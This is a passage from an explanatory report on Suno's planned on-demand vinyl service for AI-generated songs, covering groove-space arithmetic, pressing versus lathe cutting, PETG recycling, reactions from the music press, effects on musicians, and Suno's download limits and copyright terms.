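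Suno also says it will make the record from the customer's "final mix". In a studio, the mix is the balanced recording that a mastering engineer then adapts for release. Suno's songs arrive as finished recordings, and many customers will never have heard of mastering, but the music still has to be fitted to the groove. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches AI-Generated Music Vinyl Service* (2026) notes that Suno has not described its mastering. Software could master the songs automatically, as in the patent application that probably covers elasticStage's system. If songs are not mastered for vinyl, loud ones are likely to suffer most.

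Simpson and Nakamura both point out that, at $45, one record would cost about as much as a new LP by an established artist. ArtistDirect compares it with a $39.98 limited edition of Curtis Mayfield's *Super Fly*, pressed in PVC by a specialist plant. Buyers of that edition share the set-up cost, while each Suno record would have only one buyer.

### A record as a gift

Suno presents the record mainly as a gift or keepsake. On its page, Suno proposes songs written for anniversaries and birthdays, or an "inside joke that became an anthem", according to Music Business Worldwide. It also suggests pressing a song "because it's too good to live on a screen". The waiting-list form includes the question "Ready to hear yourself on vinyl?", which Townsend found ironic.

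The spokesperson said the purpose was to explore ways of giving people physical versions of their music, which leaves Suno room to change or drop the plan. Nakamura notes that Suno has announced no shop page for fans and no royalties, so the service is of little use to a musician who wants to sell records.

A birthday song also doesn't need as durable or quiet a record as an album for sale. The recipient may play it a few times and keep it on a shelf, and may forgive some surface noise. But Suno has made a specific claim about how it will manufacture the record, and a record at the 46-minute limit has little groove space to spare.

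### What 46 minutes leaves room for

The August accounts do not give a playing speed, but a 12-inch record that holds 46 minutes almost certainly plays at 33 1/3 revolutions per minute, or about 767 revolutions for a 23-minute side. Suno's limit is traditional, since Columbia's first LPs in 1948 also held about 23 minutes a side.

The width available for those turns comes from a published standard. RIAA's *Disc Phonograph Records for Home Use* (1978) sets the outermost recorded groove of a 12-inch record at a diameter of no more than 292.1 millimetres and the innermost at no less than 120.6. Half the difference is the usable radius:

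(292.1 − 120.6) / 2 = 85.75 millimetres

Dividing this space by 767 turns gives about 0.11 millimetres a turn. Other standards hardly change the result. The German standard of 1981, as listed in the *Comparative Table of Standards for 30cm LP*, allows music slightly closer to the edge and as far in as a diameter of 115 millimetres, which adds less than 4% to the space.

The groove itself uses part of each turn's space. If p is the spacing between turns and w is the width of the groove, two neighbouring turns that swing towards each other will just touch when each moves by

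A = (p − w) / 2.

The RIAA gives the width of a mono groove as 0.056 millimetres, which is also common on the plastic blanks used for lathe cutting. The table's values are based on that width and on the assumption that the turns are evenly spaced.

| Minutes a side | Turns | Spacing | Room to swing either way | Level compared with 23 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 500 | 0.172 mm | 0.058 mm | +6 dB |
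| 20 | 667 | 0.129 mm | 0.036 mm | +2 dB |
| 23 | 767 | 0.112 mm | 0.028 mm | 0 dB |
| 26 | 867 | 0.099 mm | 0.021 mm | −2 dB |

A 15-minute side has about 50% more space per turn than a 23-minute side. The groove's own width stays the same, so all the extra space is available for its swing, which can double. That allows about 6 decibels more volume. With a narrower groove of 0.035 millimetres, the average that the 1987 international standard requires, the gain is about 5 decibels.

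The bass note from the first section, at 50 vibrations a second, makes the groove swing about 0.023 millimetres after the standard bass reduction, which just fits on a 23-minute side. At twice the level, the swing is 0.045 millimetres, which fits on a 15-minute side but not on a 20-minute one. Real music is less regular than a steady tone, and variable groove spacing and stereo bass both change the room available.

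Suno's 46-minute limit applies to the whole record, and the August accounts mention no limit per side. Songs rarely divide evenly between two sides. A customer who puts 26 minutes on one side and 20 on the other stays within the limit, but the bass note no longer fits on the longer side at its original level. Suno could prevent this by setting a limit per side or suggesting a better running order. A customer who cares about the sound could also choose only 30 minutes of music.

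The RIAA states that the dimensions in its standard are meant to make records and players fit each other, and that meeting them does not imply any level of quality.

### "A genuine pressed record, not a novelty cut"

Suno's claim has a fairly clear technical meaning. In 1958 the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, defined two kinds of disc, and the *Comparative Table* reproduces the definitions. A direct recording is playable as soon as it is cut. Pressings are "copies of direct recordings obtained by a pressing operation" like the one used for ordinary commercial records. By that definition, Suno's records are pressed only if a machine moulds them from something that already carries the groove.

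Suno might have a cheap way to make a stamper. Conventional methods are far too expensive, since even National Audio's simplified package works out to about $600 for one copy. A company would have to skip most of the mastering and plating, perhaps by carving a mould directly with a laser, as the 2021 US patent describes. The patent does not show that anyone has built a working machine, and no company is known to sell single records made this way.

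The choice of plastic does not rule out moulding. In Abbey Road's *Mastering Engineer Geoff Pesche on cutting EcoRecord for Coldplay's Moon Music* (2024), Pesche says that the manufacturer Sonopress has made high-quality pressings from PET, the plastic used in drinks bottles and a close relative of PETG. The records were for a Coldplay album, so the cost of the stampers was spread over many copies.

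Direct cutting fits the known facts better. PETG is the usual plastic for lathe-cut records, and a lathe can make a single copy without stampers. The price is also realistic, because elasticStage already sells single PETG records for less and almost certainly cuts them. This doesn't show that elasticStage is Suno's supplier, since many companies cut PETG and Suno has named no partner.

Cutting could also work for a fairly large number of orders. If 1% of Suno's 2 million subscribers each ordered a full record, cutting them would take about 640 machine-days, or roughly three weeks for 30 machines running nonstop. Handling and failed cuts would add to that. Suno would need a sizeable factory or a supplier that already has one, and a waiting list would help it judge how much capacity to arrange.

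The main evidence that the records aren't lathe-cut is Suno's statement. It could be accurate, or Suno could be using "pressed" loosely, as journalists and other sellers do. "Not a novelty cut" might mean only that the records are better than cheap lathe cuts. Some lathes emboss the groove by pushing a stylus into the plastic, and a marketing department could call that pressing even though it involves no mould.

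The remaining possibility is an undisclosed process, such as shaping the groove of each finished disc with a laser. Nakamura notes that Suno and elasticStage both claim they can press single records, but neither has published its process in detail. He treats Suno's claim as unproven until people hear the records. elasticStage's founder says the company uses no stampers, but its secret process so far looks much like a well-automated lathe, so a company's secrecy is weak evidence that its process is new.

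Gizmodo reported that Suno's page also promised that "the first pressing run goes to the waitlist". In an ordinary factory, a run is a batch of identical records made from one set of stampers. Suno's customers will all choose different songs, so they cannot share stampers, and the "run" is presumably the first batch of orders. Direct cutting is the most likely method, but an expert examining one of the records could find that it was made another way.

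### What an inspection could show

The start of the groove can help identify a lathe-cut record. The cutter usually has to enter the finished disc itself, and a microscope may show the mark it left. For a pressed 12-inch record, engineers usually cut the master on a 14-inch lacquer, so the cutter enters outside the area that becomes the finished record. RIAA's standard accordingly has the lead-in groove begin at the record's edge.

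The disc's profile is a weaker clue to whether a record was pressed or cut on a lathe. The RIAA's drawing of a 12-inch record shows a contoured disc, nominally 1.9 millimetres thick, and a press moulds that shape. Blanks for lathe cutting are often flat sheets. However, a factory could cut the groove into a moulded, contoured blank, or press a flat record.

Labels are similarly unreliable evidence of how a record was made. A glued label suggests a lathe cut, since a PVC press bonds paper labels without glue, but a manufacturer can also stick a label on a moulded disc. Vinylacy, which sells what it calls pressed records, describes the printing on cut ones as glued to the surface.

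Two copies of the same record would be more useful than one, because comparing them could show whether they were pressed from the same stampers or cut separately. Pressed copies would share tiny faults at the same points in the groove, including clicks that are not in the original song, while separately cut copies would have different faults. The test would fail if Suno made new stampers for every copy, though that would be very unusual for an order of two.

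A grey patch of nonfill would be strong evidence that a record was pressed, because nonfill is a moulding fault. But even a pressed record might be noisy, so buyers would learn more from a recording of the silence between songs than from the word Suno uses for how the records are made.

### Whether PETG is "eco-friendly"

Suno calls the plastic "eco-friendly". Some reports extended the claim, with TechRadar applying it to how Suno sources the material and Jenke (2026), in *Nightmares On Wax*, applying it to the process. Suno has published no figures to support any version of the claim.

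PETG has an advantage in production. Factories make PVC from vinyl chloride, a gas that causes cancer in workers exposed to enough of it. More than half the weight of pure PVC is chlorine, so burning it releases hydrogen chloride and, in poor conditions, toxic dioxins. PETG contains no chlorine, though it still usually comes from oil and gas. It is about 8% less dense than PVC, which would save roughly 15 grams on a disc 1.9 millimetres thick.

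The claim is weakest on recycling. ArtistDirect calls PETG recyclable, and a factory can melt and reuse clean scraps. But in household recycling, bottle recyclers generally do not want PETG mixed with PET, despite the similar names. They dry PET flakes at around 160°C before melting them, and PETG softens at about 80°C, so it turns sticky and makes the flakes clump.

The records' black colour makes recycling even harder. Sorting machines often identify plastics by the infrared light they reflect, and the carbon pigment in most black plastic absorbs that light. A black PETG record in a household recycling bin would probably end up as waste or contaminate other recycling. PVC records are no better suited to household recycling, since PVC also damages recycled PET. Record factories can reuse their own PVC scraps, and GZ Media's listening tests suggest that recycled PVC doesn't have to sound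 worse.

Recycled material would strengthen Suno's case. Pesche worked on Coldplay records made with plastic from old bottles. Suno has not said whether its PETG contains any recycled plastic, or whether it will take back unwanted records.

The manufacturing method could matter more than the choice of plastic. A lathe removes only a thin thread of waste from each disc. To press a single copy conventionally, a plant would use lacquers, silver, nickel baths and several trial records, and make stampers it would not need again. Without a new process, Suno could hardly press one-off records in an eco-friendly way.

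Making records to order avoids unsold copies for a musician who would otherwise have pressed 300. But most of Suno's customers would otherwise have made no record, so each of their orders adds a disc, a sleeve and a parcel.

The parcel may outweigh the plastic. Assume that it weighs half a kilogram and travels 6,000 kilometres by air, and that air freight emits about 0.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each tonne carried one kilometre:

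0.0005 tonnes × 6,000 km × 0.6 = 1.8 kilograms

Making 170 grams of plastic emits about 0.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide, at about 3 kilograms per kilogram of plastic. These rough figures suggest that flying the disc a long way would emit several times as much as making its material. A lorry emits far less over the same distance. Any LP bought by mail has the same problem, and a factory near the customer would solve most of it.

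PETG is a reasonable way to avoid chlorine, but it does not make a new, individually shipped record eco-friendly. To make a serious case that it is, Suno would need to publish the disc's recycled content, its place of manufacture and a full carbon estimate.

### What Suno has not disclosed

Suno has not given a launch date or a delivery time, so buyers can't yet count on a record arriving in time for a birthday or anniversary. People on the waiting list get first access, in the order they joined. Suno has not said which countries it will ship to or what shipping will cost. A buyer far from the factory could pay well over $45.

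Suno has not named the company that will make the records or said where the factory is. According to ArtistDirect, it also has not disclosed the weight of the disc or how it will test it. Suno promises to check every record, but paying someone $20 an hour to listen to a full 46-minute record would cost about $15, a third of the price. Suno will more likely inspect the discs by eye, play short samples or use automated tests, any of which could miss a fault in the middle of a song.

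Suno also has not said which plans will include the service. The company said that under its licensing deal with Warner Music Group, only paying users would be able to download songs, according to Music Business Worldwide. If Suno sold records to people on the free plan, they could own a physical copy of a song they are not allowed to download. Limiting the service to subscribers would avoid that inconsistency but exclude many people who want just one birthday song.

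It is also unclear whether uploaded recordings would qualify. TechRadar reported that only songs generated on Suno would, and Nakamura thought the phrase "from your Suno library" sounded restrictive, but the library can also hold recordings that users have uploaded. Many songs fall between these categories. Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming* reports that users can shape songs with uploaded audio, and that since March 2026 subscribers have been able to generate songs with AI versions of their own voices. If Suno excluded uploaded recordings, it would need to decide whether to exclude these songs too.

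Wyeth and Simpson both suggest that a producer could fill a record with drum breaks and separate instrument tracks, play it on a turntable and sample the result to capture the sound of vinyl. If Suno accepts uploads, the producer could use their own recordings as well as generated ones.

Uploads would also make content checks more important, because a user could upload somebody else's song and order a copy. SoundCloud asks musicians to declare samples and provide licences before it accepts a release for vinyl. The August accounts do not mention a comparable review of music or artwork at Suno, or what would happen if Suno rejected a record after the customer had paid.

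They don't mention refunds either. Sellers of personalised goods often refuse returns from customers who change their minds, since nobody else is likely to buy the item. A skipping record is an obvious fault, but a noisy one is harder to judge. Suno would have to decide how much crackle entitles a customer to a new copy, and whether to replace a disc that sounds bad because the customer put 26 minutes of loud music on one side.

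## How the music press, record buyers and Suno users responded

Most of the published response to Suno Vinyl came from technology and music journalists in the first two weeks of August 2026, and most of them disliked the idea. Nakamura described the reaction outside Suno's own users as mixed and often openly hostile, but named nobody. Searches found no statement about the service from a record shop, a record cutter or an identified Suno user, so it isn't clear what record buyers or Suno's customers in general think of it.

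### What journalists and readers wrote

In Gizmodo, James Pero called the planned records "slop", slang for AI material made quickly and with little care. He described vinyl as one of the last "icons of ownership" and accused Suno of desecrating it. He said he would stay at home with his "unenjoyable guitar", a reference to a remark by Suno's chief executive, quoted in the article, that "it's not really enjoyable to make music now" because it takes so much time and practice.

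What Hi-Fi?'s *Now not even vinyl records are free from AI slop* listed the lawsuits against Suno and a data breach that exposed the details of more than 55 million users, and called all this the opposite of what its writers love about vinyl. Much of that complaint is about how Suno behaves as a company and would apply equally to any other product it sold.

RouteNote, which distributes musicians' songs to streaming services, said that putting AI songs on records "feels like sacrilege" because fans buy records partly to support musicians and to enjoy the ritual of playing them. Musicians are RouteNote's customers, so it has a reason to take their side.

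Simpson, writing for MusicRadar, was much friendlier. She thought the price competitive for a one-off, saw a use for the records in sampling, and suggested that they could become very valuable if their makers later found success. Their value would also depend on each record staying unique. Tom Bedford of TechRadar understood that Suno would make only one record per creation, but other August accounts do not mention a ban on reordering.

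Five of the six reader comments under Wyeth's Gearnews article were hostile, including one that called the product "instant landfill". The sixth called it a great idea. So few people, all of whom chose to comment on a music-equipment website, are a poor sample of wider opinion.

### Whether vinyl's value comes from human work

Bedford gave the fullest version of the argument from craft. He values records for their mistakes and imperfections, which he considers human, and he thinks songs made by software turn the format into a fake. Some of those imperfections don't come from the musicians, though. Crackle comes from the disc and the needle, so a Suno record would have it too. But a Suno song may have no person playing or singing on it, and a listener may reasonably care about that.

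TechRadar's *I'm old enough to remember when musicians wanted to ban synths* considers whether dislike of AI music is another panic like the one over synthesisers. Its writer thinks that fully AI-generated artists have so far imitated other people's music without the personality that makes it matter, and worries that musicians will start copying AI songs if streaming platforms reward them. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a synthesiser player still has to choose the notes, while a Suno user can get a complete song from a one-line description.

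Some users do much more than that. In *Suno (Music AI)*, a forum thread that predates Suno Vinyl, one musician described writing lyrics, generating versions until one matched the original idea, and then separating the parts, changing the vocal melodies and rearranging everything in other software. The musician would never publish a raw Suno track as finished. A hobbyist in another thread, *Every Once In a While*, writes songs and uses AI to produce them. Judged by craft, their songs would deserve a vinyl record more than an unedited birthday song would. But the first musician finishes songs outside Suno, so those songs could go on a Suno record only if the company accepts uploads.

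Scientific American reports that recent research suggests people often struggle to tell AI-generated songs from human-made ones. Ohio University's *Your new favorite band may be AI* (2025) reports that The Velvet Sundown had nearly a million monthly listeners on Spotify before people learned the band was AI-generated. That is weak evidence of devotion, since a monthly listener may have heard one song on a playlist. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Song Generator Suno Releases New Model Developed With Warner Music*, observed that AI songs were climbing the charts while critics called them slop or theft.

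This evidence counts against the claim that AI songs always sound soulless. People who care where a song came from may still object, just as someone who wanted an original painting would not be satisfied with a good forgery. The evidence is also of limited relevance to Suno Vinyl, because people ordering a record already know who or what made the music. That knowledge could lower their opinion of the song, or raise it if they wrote the words for someone they love.

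People in the record business say vinyl appeals both as music and as something to collect. BPI's *A new wave of global British breakthrough talent helps UK recorded music* (2025) reports that Neil Gibbons of Key Production, a British company that arranges record manufacturing, said fans were building deeper connections with artists by playing whole albums and collecting several formats. RAMP's *RIAA Releases ’25 Year End Music Revenue Report* quotes Mitch Glazier, who runs the RIAA, calling vinyl "both a listening experience and collectable art". Both men have an interest in selling records, and neither was describing a survey. Still, if Gibbons is right, most Suno records would lack the main attraction, because there is no artist for a fan to feel close to. Buyers would have to feel attached to the person who made the song or the person it is about.

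Some listeners also saw vinyl as a refuge from AI. Negative White's *The Fake Kind of Vinyl*, an essay written before Suno's announcement, called the format "a welcome deterrent to AI-generated trash". Cost was probably much of the deterrent, because someone had to believe in the music enough to pay for dozens of copies. Ordering a single copy removes most of that risk, whatever the music is like.

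At least one record seller welcomed AI music. In September 2024 the online shop Ziggy Records (2024) marked its opening with a lime-green record of AI-generated songs and promised the profits to a music education charity. Its owner, Mark Hoover, said that "everything sounds better on vinyl, even AI". He was promoting a new shop, and one publicity project is weak evidence of how other shops would treat such records.

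### Whether the discs are waste

Pero complained that Suno Vinyl would waste resources, and Nakamura reports that critics expect the records to end up unplayed. Using PETG plastic instead, whatever its merits, would not address their objection that nobody needed the records in the first place.

Suno records would use little plastic compared with the existing record trade. If 1% of Suno's 2 million subscribers each ordered one 170-gram record, the discs would weigh 3.4 tonnes. Americans bought 46.8 million records in 2025, according to RIAA (2026), which would weigh about 8,000 tonnes at 170 grams each. Many of those records may also go unplayed, particularly when fans buy the same album in several colours, so the objection that Suno records may sit on a shelf applies to much of ordinary collecting too.

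But an unwanted Suno record would be harder to pass on. A second-hand shop can usually find a buyer for a well-known album, while nobody else may want a song about a stranger's anniversary. The objection that these records are wasteful is therefore fairly strong for those their owners stop wanting, but weak as a claim about total waste. Owners can also value a keepsake record without playing it, as they would a framed photograph. The price should discourage some careless orders.

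### Whether the records take money or factory time from musicians

Vinyl sales were growing strongly when Suno made its announcement. The table combines the RIAA's annual figures with those in its *2026 Mid Year Music Industry Revenue Report* (2026). The British revenue comes from *New generation of British artists helped UK recorded music market* (2026) by the BPI, the British record companies' trade body, and the number of records comes from the BPI's earlier report.

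| Market and period | Records sold | Change on a year earlier | Revenue | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2025 | 46.8 million | +7.9% | $1,042.9 million | +9.3% |
| US, January–June 2026 | 26.5 million | +20.9% | $543.8 million | +17.7% |
| UK, 2025 | 7.6 million | +13.3% | £174.7 million | +19.9% |

The US revenue, counted at the wholesale prices shops pay, averaged about $20.52 a record in the first half of 2026. Music Week reports that British sales on Record Store Day, an annual event at independent shops, were 25% higher in 2026 than the year before.

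AI music and vinyl have thus grown at the same time, but this does not prove that AI did no harm. Record sales might have grown faster without AI, and big stars' sales can offset smaller musicians' losses in the totals. Taylor Swift's *The Life of a Showgirl* alone sold more than 147,000 records in the UK in 2025, about 2% of the market.

A rough upper limit helps with the direct effect of Suno Vinyl. Suppose again that Suno sells 20,000 records, and that every buyer would otherwise have bought one LP by a human artist. At US wholesale prices the lost sales would be

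20,000 × $20.52 ≈ $410,000,

or less than 0.1% of US vinyl revenue for six months. If only one buyer in ten would have bought another record, the loss falls to about $41,000. Even if all 2 million subscribers ordered a copy, the total would equal about 4% of the records sold in the US in 2025, and Suno's subscribers do not all live there.

Some people would plausibly buy a Suno record instead of another record, particularly as a gift. Michigan Public (2025) carried an NPR story about a fan who paid about $38 for a purple copy of Lil Wayne's new album, plus tax and more than $10 for shipping. A Suno record would cost about as much, and few people would buy a friend both. But Bedford hoped that Suno Vinyl might lead its customers to discover older records, and someone who buys a turntable to play a birthday song may well buy other music for it.

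The average understates how much lost sales would hurt a small musician. Bedford noted that bands make far more on physical products than on streaming, while a member of a DJ forum wrote in the thread *AI Slop* that there was "essentially zero profit" in having records pressed. Both can be right, because the profit depends on how many records a band sells. At National Audio's prices, 300 pressed records cost $1,668, so a band selling them at $25 needs 67 buyers to cover the manufacturing. After that, most of each sale is profit. Losing a few buyers could therefore determine whether the band makes another record.

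Musicians probably lose more when somebody makes a song without hiring anyone than when that person orders a record of it. Michael McFarland, a Cleveland musician, told WYSU (2026), a public radio station in Ohio, that people used to pay a studio $400 to $800 to have a song arranged, played and recorded. He had earned money that way himself. A customer who would have paid for that work but uses Suno instead costs a musician several hundred dollars. But many people would never have paid that much for a song about a family joke, so no musician loses work when they use Suno.

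Another worry is that Suno's records could take up factory time. Independent musicians have long waited months for pressing plants while the biggest stars went ahead of them, as eCoustics complained when SoundCloud introduced its service. Demand has since grown, and Music Week reported a 50% rise in vinyl orders at Key Production in 2025. If plants had to press 20,000 different Suno records in the usual way, they would need stampers for 40,000 sides. This would badly delay other orders, but the stampers cost too much for this to be done at $45 a copy.

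Suno's records seem likely to be cut directly, in which case they would not use the presses. Musicians could still face delays if Suno hired a factory that already makes their on-demand records, because Suno's orders would join the same queue. If Suno paid for new machines, the extra capacity could eventually help musicians. Nobody outside the company can yet tell which is more likely.

### The case for a private keepsake

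Nakamura thinks the likely customers are hobbyists who want a physical copy of something they made, and calls them "a real market". Their records are most fairly compared to a printed book of family photographs. The pictures may not meet professional standards, but nobody expects the book to compete with a photographer's work in a bookshop. Similarly, a couple's anniversary song would never have been released commercially, and the owner of the record does not have to persuade anyone else that it deserves to be on vinyl.

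This is a good answer to people who think bad music should not be on records. It is a less complete answer to musicians who object to how Suno trained its models, because private and public songs come from the same software. That objection applies most clearly to songs made before v6. The answer would also be weaker if Suno added a shop where users could sell their records. Music Business Worldwide reports that Suno already invites customers on its page to press "a banger" as well as a gift.

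Nobody knows how many people want such a keepsake. Vinyl sales measure demand for music by artists buyers have chosen, and listening studies measure how people judge songs, so neither measures demand for Suno Vinyl. The August accounts don't include the size of the waiting list, which is free to join. Bedford pointed out that Google searches for Suno fell 10% in the month to early August, but people who already have the app have little reason to search for it.

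## What a customer may do with a Suno song

Most people who order a birthday or anniversary record will only want to keep it or give it away, but some will want to sell copies or stop others from using the song. Their rights depend on Suno's terms, which changed on 3 September 2026, and on copyright law. Suno has not announced separate terms for the vinyl service, so the terms described below are its general ones for songs.

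### Who owns a song under Suno's terms

Suno used to have a simple rule: subscribers owned the songs they made while paying, and Suno owned the songs people made for free. The rule appears in Suno's *Who owns an extension?*, a help page that was online in March 2025. Free users could still use their songs non-commercially if they credited Suno, according to The Conversation's *AI can make up songs now, but who owns the copyright?*

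Suno defines commercial use as earning money from a song. Its page *What rights do I have with a paid subscription?* lists streaming, films and selling an album independently as examples, and Suno takes no share of the income. *What is non-commercial use?* defines non-commercial use as listening to a song or sharing it with friends. Neither page mentions records, but giving one to a friend looks like non-commercial sharing, and selling one is plainly commercial use.

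The plan that counts is the one the user was on when they made the song. Subscribing later doesn't allow them to sell their free songs, although Suno may make exceptions for particular ones, as it explains in Suno's *If I subscribe, can I distribute songs from my free plan?*

Within weeks of settling with Warner Music Group in November 2025, Suno revised a help page to tell subscribers that "you generally are not considered the owner of the songs", because Suno had generated them, according to Music In Africa's *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership*. Subscribers kept the right to sell the songs. The new wording either did not last or did not reach every page. Dynamoi's *Can You Sell Suno Music?* reports that Suno's help centre told subscribers on 7 January 2026 that they "own the songs", and Suno's *Who owns my songs after I cancel my subscription?*, also online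 that month, still called a former subscriber "the owner of the song".

Suno's help pages only explain the contract, which is its terms of service. Under the terms now in force, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service*, Suno transfers to Pro and Premier subscribers "all of its right, title and interest" in any songs they generated that Suno owns. Suno does not promise that it has any rights to transfer. Free users get no such transfer, but Suno does not expressly claim to own every free song, according to Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights*.

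### The limits on downloads

Since 3 September, a subscriber who owns a song must also download it through Suno, within their plan's allowance, before they can sell it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. The table's prices and paid-plan allowances are those Terms.Law found on Suno's website on 29 November 2026, when Suno also offered a third paid plan, Platinum. The limit of seven free downloads comes from Suno's announcement of 10 August. The number of songs on Platinum is based on the assumption that each song uses as many credits as on the other plans.

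| Plan | Price a month | Songs the user can make | Songs the user can download | Sales allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | About 10 a day | Up to 7 in total | No |
| Pro | $10 | 500 a month | 20 a month | Yes, once downloaded |
| Premier | $30 | 2,000 a month | 60 a month | Yes, once downloaded |
| Platinum | $120 | 3,000 a month | 120 a month | Yes, once downloaded |

The clause that transfers Suno's rights names only the Pro and Premier plans, not Platinum, the most expensive one. That may be an oversight, since Suno advertises commercial use on Platinum too.

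The seven free downloads may be available only to older accounts. *Suno Download Limits*, published by Suno's rival Mubert, reports, citing Suno's help centre, that accounts opened since 3 September get only occasional trial downloads. That would fit Terms.Law's finding that the free plan has no monthly allowance.

According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, a song counts once toward the download limit no matter how often the user downloads it, and its separate instrument tracks are included. Unused downloads expire at the end of the month. Users can buy more, and Premier subscribers can download without limit from Suno Studio, the company's editing software. The limits also apply to songs made before September.

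Suno says the limits will make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music". People have flooded streaming services with AI songs, in some cases using fake plays to collect royalties. But Suno had already announced limits in November 2025 as part of the Warner deal, so fraud was probably not the only reason. The original limits were stricter and allowed no downloads of songs made on the free plan.

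Udio, a rival song generator, went further and disabled downloads entirely after settling with Universal Music Group in October 2025. Whittaker (2025), in *Udio × Universal*, pointed out that Udio had told users they "own their output", yet they could now play and remix it only inside Udio. Under those rules, a Udio user could hardly have a record made. Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, argued in February 2026 for "open studios, not walled gardens", and a record service fits that position.

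### A record as another way off the platform

Suno has not said whether putting a song on a record will count as a download, though both take the song off its platform. If it does, filling a 46-minute record with songs of three and a half minutes each would use about 13 of a Pro subscriber's 20 monthly downloads. A free user with all seven downloads left could fill about half a record.

Suno has little reason to worry that people will use records to commit fraud. At $45 for 13 songs, they would pay about $3.50 a song before shipping, then have to record each one back into a computer. Warner may still care, because it negotiated limits on how songs leave the platform. No public information shows whether its agreement with Suno covers records.

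Suno's terms also prohibit getting a copy of a song, for example by recording it, except through a download channel that Suno provides. Gearnews and MusicRadar suggest that producers could play a Suno record and sample the result, but the terms, read literally, would prohibit this. They might also prohibit the record itself, though Suno would presumably treat its own product as an approved copy.

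A customer who wants to sell records should download the songs first, whatever Suno decides about vinyl. According to Terms.Law, the right to sell downloaded songs survives if the subscriber later cancels, but songs they never downloaded cannot be sold. Suno also allows people to convert permitted downloads to other formats, which presumably includes having another company cut them on a record.

The general terms would leave buyers of a faulty record with little protection. Payments are final unless Suno decides otherwise, and ConductAtlas quotes a clause limiting Suno's liability to the greater of $100 and the customer's last six months of payments. Consumer law in many countries gives buyers of defective goods stronger rights. Suno may write different terms for records before it sells any.

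### Why owning a song is different from having copyright

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Suno can promise not to object when a subscriber sells a song, but that promise does not stop a stranger from copying it. The subscriber needs copyright to prevent copying, and Suno doesn't guarantee that the song has any.

A recorded song normally has two copyrights, one for the composition (the music and lyrics) and one for the sound recording. In the US, both require a human author. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the systems then available, writing a prompt does not make someone the author of the result. The prompt conveys ideas, and the system determines how to express them. For example, someone who asks for "chill acoustic pop" has not composed a melody. The Office compared repeated prompting to re-rolling dice, because the user gets more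 results to choose from but no more control over each one.

People who contribute more can have copyright in their part. If a user's own lyrics or melody can be heard in the finished song, they remain the author of that material. Creative editing or arrangement can also qualify, and the Office said it would judge case by case the use of tools that change selected parts of a work. That could help someone who uses v6 to rework a song line by line. The choice and order of songs on a record might also qualify for a narrow copyright, which would protect the tracklist as a whole but not the individual songs.

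Terms.Law suggests that generating dozens of versions and choosing carefully among them may help establish authorship. The Office's dice comparison makes that doubtful if the user only picks a favourite. Writing lyrics or recording an instrument is a much safer way to claim authorship.

The courts have since supported the requirement for a human author. In March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Because Thaler claimed no human author, the appeals court did not have to decide how much a person using AI must contribute to count as an author. Jason Allen, who says he used at least 624 prompts to make a picture, sued the Office in 2024 over that question.

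*They Didn't Own the Music Used to Create the Platform*, by PCAM, which represents composers, calls Suno's transfer of rights "legally meaningless in practice" because there is no copyright to transfer. That is probably right in the US for a song made only from a prompt. But the transfer clause still makes it hard for Suno to claim a subscriber's song as its own later, and it could transfer a copyright in another country.

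Britain's 1988 copyright act gives 50 years of protection to computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for the work as its author. According to Terms.Law, this could favour Suno users, but no court has tested it on AI music, and it could favour Suno instead. In a 2006 case about a video game, *Nova v Mazooma*, the High Court decided that the game's creator, not the player, had made the arrangements for the images on the screen. If a court treated Suno like the game's creator, Pro subscribers would still get the copyright, because Suno transfers it to them, but free users would not. In December 2024 the British government consulted on abolishing this protection, so users may not be able to rely on it.

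According to a headline linked in Townsend's article, South Korea reversed a ban on copyright for AI-assisted music in 2026. The change is probably limited to a rule of the Korea Music Copyright Association, which collects royalties for songwriters. From March 2025, the association would register a song only if the songwriter declared that they had used no AI in it. Without that rule, songwriters who use AI as a tool could more easily collect royalties. A song made entirely from a prompt might still not qualify for copyright, because Korean law defines a copyright work as an expression of human thoughts and emotions.

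### Putting someone else's song on a record

Copying a composition onto a disc normally requires a mechanical licence from the songwriter or their publisher. Anyone who copies an existing recording also needs permission from its owner, usually a record company.

Under US law, once a song has come out on a recording with its owner's permission, the songwriter can do little to stop other people from recording it and selling copies if they give notice and pay a set fee. In 2026 the fee is about 13 cents a copy for a song of up to five minutes, so a record of 12 such covers would cost about $1.56. The paperwork is a bigger burden than the fee for someone who wants one disc. This licence is meant for people distributing copies to the public, so it is a poor fit for a private gift, and a customer might have to ask the publisher directly.

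The licence allows a new arrangement but not a change to the basic melody or character of the song. New words generally need the publisher's permission. The licence doesn't cover the original recording, so a user who uploads a hit and has Suno turn it into a country song may need permission from both the publisher and the record company.

Suno makes users responsible for the rights to whatever they submit. In a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, users promise that they have those rights and that nobody else's permission is needed. Shulman (2026) wrote in *Introducing v6* that Suno had added safeguards to screen uploaded audio and lyrics for unauthorised use. Software may recognise a famous recording, but it can't determine whether the user has a licence for it.

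Some existing songs need no licence because their copyright has expired or never applied. "Happy Birthday to You" has been free to use in the US since a court case ended in 2016, so a customer can put the tune on a birthday record. A particular singer's recording may still be under copyright.

### Three examples

The table applies these rules to three customers, assuming that Suno accepts their orders. The third example has two rows because the existing song could come from another Suno user or from a published artist.

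| Record | Keep it | Give it away | Sell it | Stop others copying it in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free user's birthday song, made from a prompt | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Subscriber's song with their own lyrics | Yes | Yes | Yes, after downloading it | Yes for the lyrics, probably not for the music |
| Subscriber's version of another Suno user's song | Yes, if the user allows remixes | Yes, on the same condition | No | Only any part they wrote themselves |
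| Subscriber's version of a published song | With a licence | With a licence | With a licence, after downloading it | Not the original song |

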